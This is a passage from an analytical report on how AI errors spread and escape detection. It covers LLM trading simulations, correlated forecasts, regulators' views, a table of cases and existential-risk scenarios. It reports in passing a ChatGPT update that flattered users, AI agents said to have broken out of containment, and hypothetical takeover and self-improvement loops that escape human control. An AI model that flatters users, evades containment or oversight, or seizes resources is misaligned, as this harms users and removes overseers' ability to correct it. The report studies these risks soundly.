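The third experiment added eight pieces of market commentary to every round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the misleading version, all eight claimed that the signal overstated the true value by 25–30% and told traders to use the lower figure.

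Suppose the true value has just jumped to 120 while the price is still 100. A trader who trusts the signal buys the stock, but one who trusts the commentary lowers the 120 by 25–30%, values the stock at 84 to 90, and sells. Each of these sales pushes the price further from 120.

With neutral commentary, every order from the language models pushed the price the right way. With misleading commentary, many pushed it the wrong way:

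| Model, from least to most capable | Shares traded per point of gap, sound information | Average price error, sound information | Orders in the right direction, misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

Sonnet, the most capable model, did worst in both experiments. This fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and both results have simpler explanations. With sound information, Sonnet left the largest error because it cautiously placed smaller orders, not because it misunderstood the market. It may have done worst with the misleading comments because they included an instruction and it was better at following it.

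When language models made up the whole market, the misleading commentary raised the average price error to five to seven times the baseline, which Ross and colleagues identify as a market of noise traders alone. That multiple is surprisingly large. If the price starts at 100 and noise traders ignore the true value, the price stays near 100 on average, and its average error over the run is at least about 10 points:

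(33 × 0 + 33 × 20 + 34 × 10) ÷ 100 = 10

Traders who fully accepted the commentary would hold the price 25–30% too low, an average error of 26 to 31 points, or about three times the baseline. The models may have kept selling below the price the commentary implied, or the multiple may be relative to the market with neutral commentary. In either case, the misleading comments clearly caused harm, but how much is uncertain.

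### What the simulation leaves out

In the third experiment, every trader received the same false information, and each market contained only one kind of language model. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of similar models from the effect of identical inputs. Very different models might also have sold if they had all trusted the same eight comments. A fairer test would compare a market of similar models with a mixed one, with both given the same commentary.

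Some of the similarity may also come from the set-up. All the traders started with similar holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time and then had to behave alike. Real investors start from different positions. The researchers also didn't vary the number of traders in the market, so they have not tested the formula's main prediction in this setting. The third experiment had only three runs for each set-up.

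The simulation's largest omission is traders who could profit from the mistake. In a real market, a fund manager who thought a stock selling for $85 was worth $120 would buy it, which would push the price back up. Besides the AI traders, the simulation had only traders who bought and sold at random. Human investors might not correct the price in a real market either, if they read the same commentary or had too little money to oppose everyone else. Ross and colleagues did not run the experiment with people, so it doesn't show whether language models are easier to mislead than humans.

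People might also find a market harder to interpret if AI agents set most of its prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how humans think, while humans can't reliably predict the agents. He expects this to make prices less informative, and proposes keeping separate markets where people could still trade if necessary. The second experiment could not reveal this problem, because its traders received a signal of the true value and no human had to infer anything from the price.

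### Correlated errors in real forecasts

A trader's decision depends partly on a forecast, and language models' forecasts of real events also tend to be wrong together. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had already been settled, so he could calculate each model's error:

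error = forecast probability − outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no)

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.77, the variance formula gives:

(1 − 0.77)/3 + 0.77 ≈ 0.85

Averaging the three models' forecasts therefore reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro reports.

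Part of this correlation would exist even between faultless forecasters, because an unexpected outcome gives all of them large errors in the same direction. Suppose two people independently give a 30% chance to each of many events, and 30% of the events happen. Their forecasts are as good as the evidence allows, but their errors are identical every time, at 0.3 when the event doesn't happen and −0.7 when it does. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from individual forecasters answering these questions.

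There is better evidence that the models shared real flaws. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. They were also much less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users, so many of their errors were avoidable. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more accurate but make errors that are no less correlated.

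Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had passed to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the users' combined forecast before that month with their forecast after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but most of this shift was explained by their moving towards the actual outcomes, as forecasts usually do when news arrives. The remaining shift was 0.23 percentage points for every 10 points of difference between the users' forecasts and the models', which could easily be due to chance.

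This does not show that people resist the models' errors, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also tested the influence of models from about 2025, but people in early 2023 could consult only earlier ones. Metaculus users are skilled forecasters who were beating the models, so they had little reason to copy them. An amateur investor who asks a chatbot about a stock may have more reason to copy its answer.

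The influence may have run mainly from people to models. Before ChatGPT existed, Metaculus users tended to overestimate the same kinds of events that the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few for a firm conclusion, but the models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, AI traders would mainly make a market's existing mistakes more uniform rather than add new ones.

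### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated trading disrupted markets long before language models. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Ross and colleagues report that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, and they present it as an example of algorithms with similar rules acting together.

In US regulators' account, an investment firm was using a program to sell a large number of futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price on a later date. The program aimed to match its sales to a fixed share of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold even faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts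 for five seconds.

The programs had different purposes and reacted to each other's orders, so the crash did not require a shared error about what the shares were worth. It is therefore good evidence that automated traders can spread trouble faster than people can respond, but weaker evidence about the danger of everyone using similar models. It also shows the value of trading pauses, which the simulation lacked, because even a brief one gave other buyers time to return.

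### What financial regulators have found

The Bank of England anticipated both of the simulation's main results. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025 suggested that AI could make markets more efficient but also lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets. By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The statements are compatible, because the first was about current use and the second about what agents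 could do.

Machine learning is not new to trading. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes large asset managers and systematic trading firms as early adopters. They use it for tasks such as choosing portfolios and forecasting volatility. Many of these systems look for patterns in numbers, so the evidence about language models may not apply to them.

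Language models that trade on their own are much rarer. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In November, human traders described agentic traders as "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*), though traders have an obvious interest in that view.

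Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank published in October with the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used AI agents to support decisions that people controlled. 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% gave them conditional autonomy, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy. These figures cover financial firms in general, so they don't show how much trading the agents do.

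In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also launched a simulation study with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The study, *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), will compare language models that manage portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The rule-based managers will be a more useful comparison than random noise traders. Breeden said such work could help regulators decide whether markets need a "kill switch" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse.

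Neither Breeden's speech nor the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, traces any market disruption to language-model traders. The summary attributes recent volatility to conflict in the Middle East, worries about government debt and changing expectations of AI companies' profits. It also mentions hedge funds, which often use borrowed money to follow similar strategies. Some of them apparently contributed to a rise in French government bond yields when they cut their borrowing, so traders can amplify a shock by acting alike even if they don't share a language model.

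The lack of a known case is weak evidence that AI traders are safe, because few firms let AI agents trade freely. A case could also be hard to recognise, because an investigator would need to know which orders came from AI agents, which models they used and what information they had received. Business Quarter notes that financial firms will also need ways to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do.

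## What the cases have in common and how the pathways combine

The cases differ in which pathways were at work, how long the fault lasted and how firmly the evidence ties the harm to AI.

| Case | Pathways | Who found the error, and how | How long it took | AI's causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Undetected errors, overreliance, failed monitoring | Welfare officials before launch, later tribunal members and courts | Five years from first warning to end | Fixed rule; explains the reach, not the unlawful method |
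| US health care score | Biased decisions, undetected errors | Outside researchers, from medical records | Unknown; 2013–2015 data, published 2019 | Strong for who was selected; effect on health unmeasured |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Biased decisions, failed monitoring | Data protection authority, from the scorecards | Nationality in use for at least two and a half years | Partial; recovery rules did most of the damage |
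| Medical imaging | Overreliance, undetected errors | Researchers who knew the diagnoses | Not applicable | Strong in experiments, but AI improved results in the largest trial |
| *Payne v. State* | Undetected errors, overreliance | Georgia Supreme Court, on appeal | Until after the trial judge's order | Strong; the prosecutor admitted not checking AI citations |
| Experiments on checking AI answers | Overreliance, undetected errors | Researchers who knew the answers | Not applicable | Firm in one randomised experiment, suggestive in others |
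| Amazon outages | Overreliance, failed monitoring | Amazon, after services failed | Hours | Disputed |
| ChatGPT update | Undetected errors, failed monitoring | OpenAI staff, from the model's replies | About three days | Certain for the flattery; harm to users unmeasured |
| Claude faults of 2025 | Undetected errors, failed monitoring | Users complained, then engineers traced the bugs | Up to six weeks, longer on one platform | Certain for the poor answers; the bugs were in the surrounding software |
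| Workday | Biased decisions (alleged) | No finding yet | In court since February 2023 | Unproven |
| Simulated stock market | Undetected errors shared by many models | Researchers who set the true value | Not applicable | Firm in the simulation, untested in real markets |

### Why some faults lasted hours and others years

Faults lasted hours or days when anyone could see them, and weeks or years when they looked like normal output. The complexity of the system mattered less. Robodebt used arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand, and it ran for more than four years. The model behind ChatGPT is far more complex, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the flattery was obvious. This pattern may partly reflect which cases are known, since the table can't include faults in complex models that nobody has found.

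Finding a fault also did not always stop it. Officials had described Robodebt's flaw before the scheme began, and Claude's users complained before engineers understood the cause. A catch rate should therefore count an error as caught only when someone corrects it.

Amazon and OpenAI found their own faults quickly, and both had a commercial reason to look. When the harm fell on patients, parents or people on benefits, an outsider usually had to expose the fault or force a change. There are too few cases to separate the effect of incentives from that of visibility, since the faults that hurt a company's business were also the easiest to see.

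The number of organisations operating a system affects how its errors are fixed more than how they are found. A court could end Robodebt by threatening the legal position of one agency. When hundreds of organisations use the same score, no single one is responsible for the consequences, although the vendor can correct the score everywhere with one update. Correcting the software is much easier than undoing the harm. OpenAI could restore its old model but could not undo the decisions people had made on the new one's advice, and Australia's refunds could not bring back anyone who had died.

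### How accuracy can reduce attention

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves and errors become rarer, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from the low-prevalence effect and from a handful of programmers who fixed fewer silent defects after a task with correct code. None of these studies followed the same reviewers as a system became more accurate.

People can learn how far to trust an assistant if they find out when it is wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received the correct answers adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy after a few questions. But such feedback may be rare in ordinary use. Financial advice can take years to prove wrong, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical or political questions never get a settled answer.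 Engineers, whose mistakes can stop a service within minutes, are therefore likely to correct their overreliance more easily than recruiters, who rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

Measured accuracy can mislead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) why the sepsis model that missed most cases in US hospitals had looked good in its developer's tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so the model was partly repeating a diagnosis a doctor had already made. That input was no help in real use, because a warning has to come before treatment. Doctors who trusted the test results would have been relying on the evidence they had.

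### Adding a second reviewer

An organisation that doubts its reviewers might add another. The formula for uncaught errors then becomes:

uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × share that both reviewers miss

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If they err independently, the share that both miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If two reviewers each miss 20% of a system's errors, and their misses are independent, 4% of the errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% still get through, and paying for the second reviewer adds no protection. For an agency whose system makes 200,000 errors a year, the difference is between 8,000 and 40,000 uncaught errors.

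Real pairs fall somewhere in between. If reviewers' misses had the correlations that Shi and colleagues measured, the shares would be:

two models: 0.04 + 0.60 × 0.16 = 13.6%

a person and a model: 0.04 + 0.41 × 0.16 ≈ 10.6%

These are only illustrations, because the correlations come from people and models answering test questions, not reviewing decisions. The better partner also depends on the task. On questions about deceptive AI, people working alone were right in a relatively large share of cases where Sonnet was wrong. On questions about bias, Sonnet was right in a large share of cases where people were wrong.

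Better reviewers can even make a worse pair. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree on more of their wrong answers. Suppose an upgrade halves each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 10%, but raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8:

before: 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 7.2%

after: 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 8.2%

The pair of reviewers now misses more, even though each reviewer has improved. This happens only if the correlation between them rises very sharply. With a correlation below about 0.69, the upgrade would still help, so the example supports measuring reviewers in pairs but does not justify keeping poor ones.

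Reviewers can also come to depend on each other without sharing a model, as the judge depended on the prosecutor in Payne's case. If each reviewer checks less carefully because another has signed, adding signatures may make everyone less careful. Withholding the first reviewer's verdict from the second removes that source of dependence, but both may still misunderstand the case in the same way.

### How a group can slip past both reviewers

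An average catch rate can hide bias just as average accuracy can. Suppose half of the agency's 200,000 errors affect people with ordinary employment records and half affect people with unusual ones. A reviewer catches 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, because the unusual records are harder to understand. The average catch rate is 60%, but 70,000 of the 80,000 errors that get through affect people with unusual records.

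The agency adds an equally skilled second reviewer who works alone. Since one reviewer misses 40% on average, a manager might expect two to miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), or 32,000 errors. The actual result is:

ordinary records: 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,000

unusual records: 100,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49,000

Together the two reviewers miss 50,000 errors, 98% of which affect people with unusual records. They never consulted each other or shared software, but their errors are correlated because they find the same cases hard. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would slowly reduce the total, but almost all the remaining errors would still affect people with unusual records. A reviewer who understood unusual employment records would help more than a third generalist.

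### How missed errors delay discovery

A fault does more harm the longer it lasts. It can last longer when reviewers catch fewer of the errors it causes, because those catches are also evidence that something is wrong, and an office with less evidence will take longer to see a pattern.

Suppose a fault causes 1,000 errors a month, and managers investigate once staff have confirmed 600. If c is the catch rate, the number of errors that get through before the investigation is:

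600 × (1 − c) ÷ c

At a catch rate of 60%, managers investigate after one month, when 400 errors have got through. At 20%, they investigate after three months, when 2,400 have got through. The catch rate is a third as high, but six times as many errors get through, because staff miss twice as many each month and the fault lasts three times as long.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that someone adds up the errors. In Robodebt, the department treated each successful appeal as an isolated case, so the fault would have continued no matter how high the catch rate was.

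Scale can also make a fault easier to catch. A strange reply that appears in millions of conversations gets noticed, and a disaster makes reviewers more careful, at least for a while. The pathways probably reinforce one another most when errors are rare, look normal and affect a small group whose complaints nobody collects.

### Accumulative existential risk

Even large harms fall far short of an existential catastrophe, which would mean human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause one. Under the decisive hypothesis, a single abrupt event causes it, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up, interact and gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a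 permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and the blackouts crash markets that AI trading had already made unstable. Years of fake media have left people distrustful, which hinders efforts to restore order. AI faults that had seemed minor worsen in the unusual conditions and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

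The four pathways explain only part of this scenario. Its cyberattacks, propaganda and surveillance are deliberate acts, and the undetected faults mainly make the crisis worse once it has begun. Cases like Robodebt therefore support the claim that institutions can have hidden weaknesses, but they are not evidence that such weaknesses would bring down a society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that it becomes permanent, since most economies recovered.

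The risk depends largely on whether AI failures cause damage faster than people repair it. Suppose a society can absorb 100 units of damage before it collapses. If AI failures add 6 units a year and repairs remove 4, it collapses in 50 years. If repairs remove 7, damage never builds up. Nobody has measured either rate. Some of the cases did lead to repairs, as when Australia changed its rules for Cabinet proposals and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. The cases also show that repair can take years and may come only after public embarrassment.

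Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which early signs would show that a society was near such a limit, and proposes simulations to study this. Kasirzadeh also recommends a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden shock or a malfunction. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. Pay for labour has long made up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so firms need people as both workers and customers.

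If AI replaces most human work, people lose influence as workers, because they have less leverage when they strike, and as consumers, because they have less to spend. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies' profits also has less financial reason to listen to citizens. The researchers argue that these changes would reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to push laws and public opinion towards replacing more.

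In a mild form of this outcome, people might stay wealthy through investments or government payments but lose their say in what the economy does. In a severe form, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people would struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grew.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar chain from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen in society rather than inside the models, by managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

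Two of the pathways could contribute to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that delegate more, so the pressure to rely on AI would come from the market as well as from habit. They also expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would spread Bainbridge's problem of lost practice across whole professions. Catching more AI errors would not prevent this kind of catastrophe, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

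The argument that people who lose their income will also lose control depends on voters failing to demand a share of AI companies' profits while they still have the power to do so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both scenarios, points out that both assume AI will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A severe social or political crisis could interrupt that progress, although it might also do great harm.

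### The "normal technology" reply

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be as transformative as electricity but to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products and from making the organisational changes needed to use them. Electricity's effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to become visible after the first central power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of predictive software in decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

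Their main remedy is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Measures that support it include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and more than one regulator. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many products would then depend on the same models and share their weaknesses.

In response to Kasirzadeh, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that entrenched bias, lost trust and concentrated power are extremely serious. They think these harms deserve more attention than a sudden takeover but are unlikely to be existential. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for such diffuse harms.

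Slow adoption offers less protection against the four pathways than it appears to. Robodebt and the older risk scores affected very large numbers of people without advanced technology. Once people have adopted a product, changes to it can also reach them at once. ChatGPT took years to gain its users, but OpenAI's faulty update reached them within two days.

Resilience also depends on learning from failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain why that can be hard. When a defect causes a car crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers. The effects of social media feeds are so hard to trace that researchers still disagree about them, and companies have had less reason to make the feeds safe. The harm from a biased hiring score is also harder to trace than the harm from a car defect. For such systems, collecting evidence has to come before resilience,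 because a society can't adapt to a harm it hasn't noticed.

### What AI progress in 2026 changes

AI's rapid progress has strengthened the case for taking the decisive hypothesis seriously. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics once said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. By September 2026 both had happened. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that many people in AI safety now expect AI to soon automate most of the work of building better AI, quickly become far more capable than any human, and transform the world much faster than electricity did.

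The same progress makes it more plausible that AI can compete with people across nearly all intellectual work, which is one premise of gradual disempowerment. It does not show that people are losing their economic role. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that US unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Those figures predate AI's mathematical breakthroughs that autumn, and employment could change later if adoption lags behind capability.

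For the accumulative hypothesis, the most relevant change is in cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can use a new model without first reorganising a company. They argue that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses, but warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have invested too little. This makes the opening cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that the rest of the scenario would follow.

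Recent progress has somewhat weakened the "normal technology" view of AI's capabilities. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries. Two months later, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The result still fits another claim in the keynote, that AI does best on tasks whose answers can be checked, since a computer can verify a proof.

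According to the keynote, Narayanan's team found that AI agents' capability rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An accuracy score of 70% could describe an agent that fails on the same 30% of tasks every time, or one that has a 30% chance of failing on any task. In the first case a company can keep the failing tasks for people, but in the second nobody knows which results to check.

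In a September note, Narayanan wrote that people can stay in control even when AI does every individual task, as long as they keep enough points of oversight in the process. Narayanan also says the "normal technology" view could fail if AI improves itself in a closed loop without people, because that could undermine their control. The disagreement with Williams's "superintelligence perspective" is therefore partly about whether companies will create such a loop, and partly about how much clinical trials, slow institutions and other outside constraints would limit its effects.

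### From the cases to a catastrophe

A path from the observed cases to an existential catastrophe would need every step in the table to hold.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One fault affects many decisions | Robodebt, the US health score, the ChatGPT update | Well established |
| People miss many of AI's errors | Experiments with doctors, programmers and others | Well established in tests, seldom measured in daily work |
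| Different systems fail on the same cases | Tests of language models | Well established in tests, little evidence from real decisions |
| One system's error sets off failures in others | The 2010 flash crash, Microsoft's server failures, the simulated market | Shown for older automation; for AI agents, mainly in laboratories |
| Failures weaken society faster than it recovers | None that measures both rates | Conjecture |
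| The damage becomes permanent | Scenarios and theoretical arguments | Conjecture |

Gradual disempowerment does not require errors, so it skips the middle steps. But its final steps, in which people lose most of their economic value and then cannot use politics to keep their influence, are also conjecture.

The last two steps are hard to test because the cases can't show a society failing to recover. Court cases ended Robodebt, the Dutch government resigned, and OpenAI reversed its update to protect a product that people were free to stop using. Each correction depended on people who had legal rights, public attention or money that someone wanted. These checks were often slow and came too late for some people, but they worked. Both catastrophic scenarios require such checks to fail together and stay broken.
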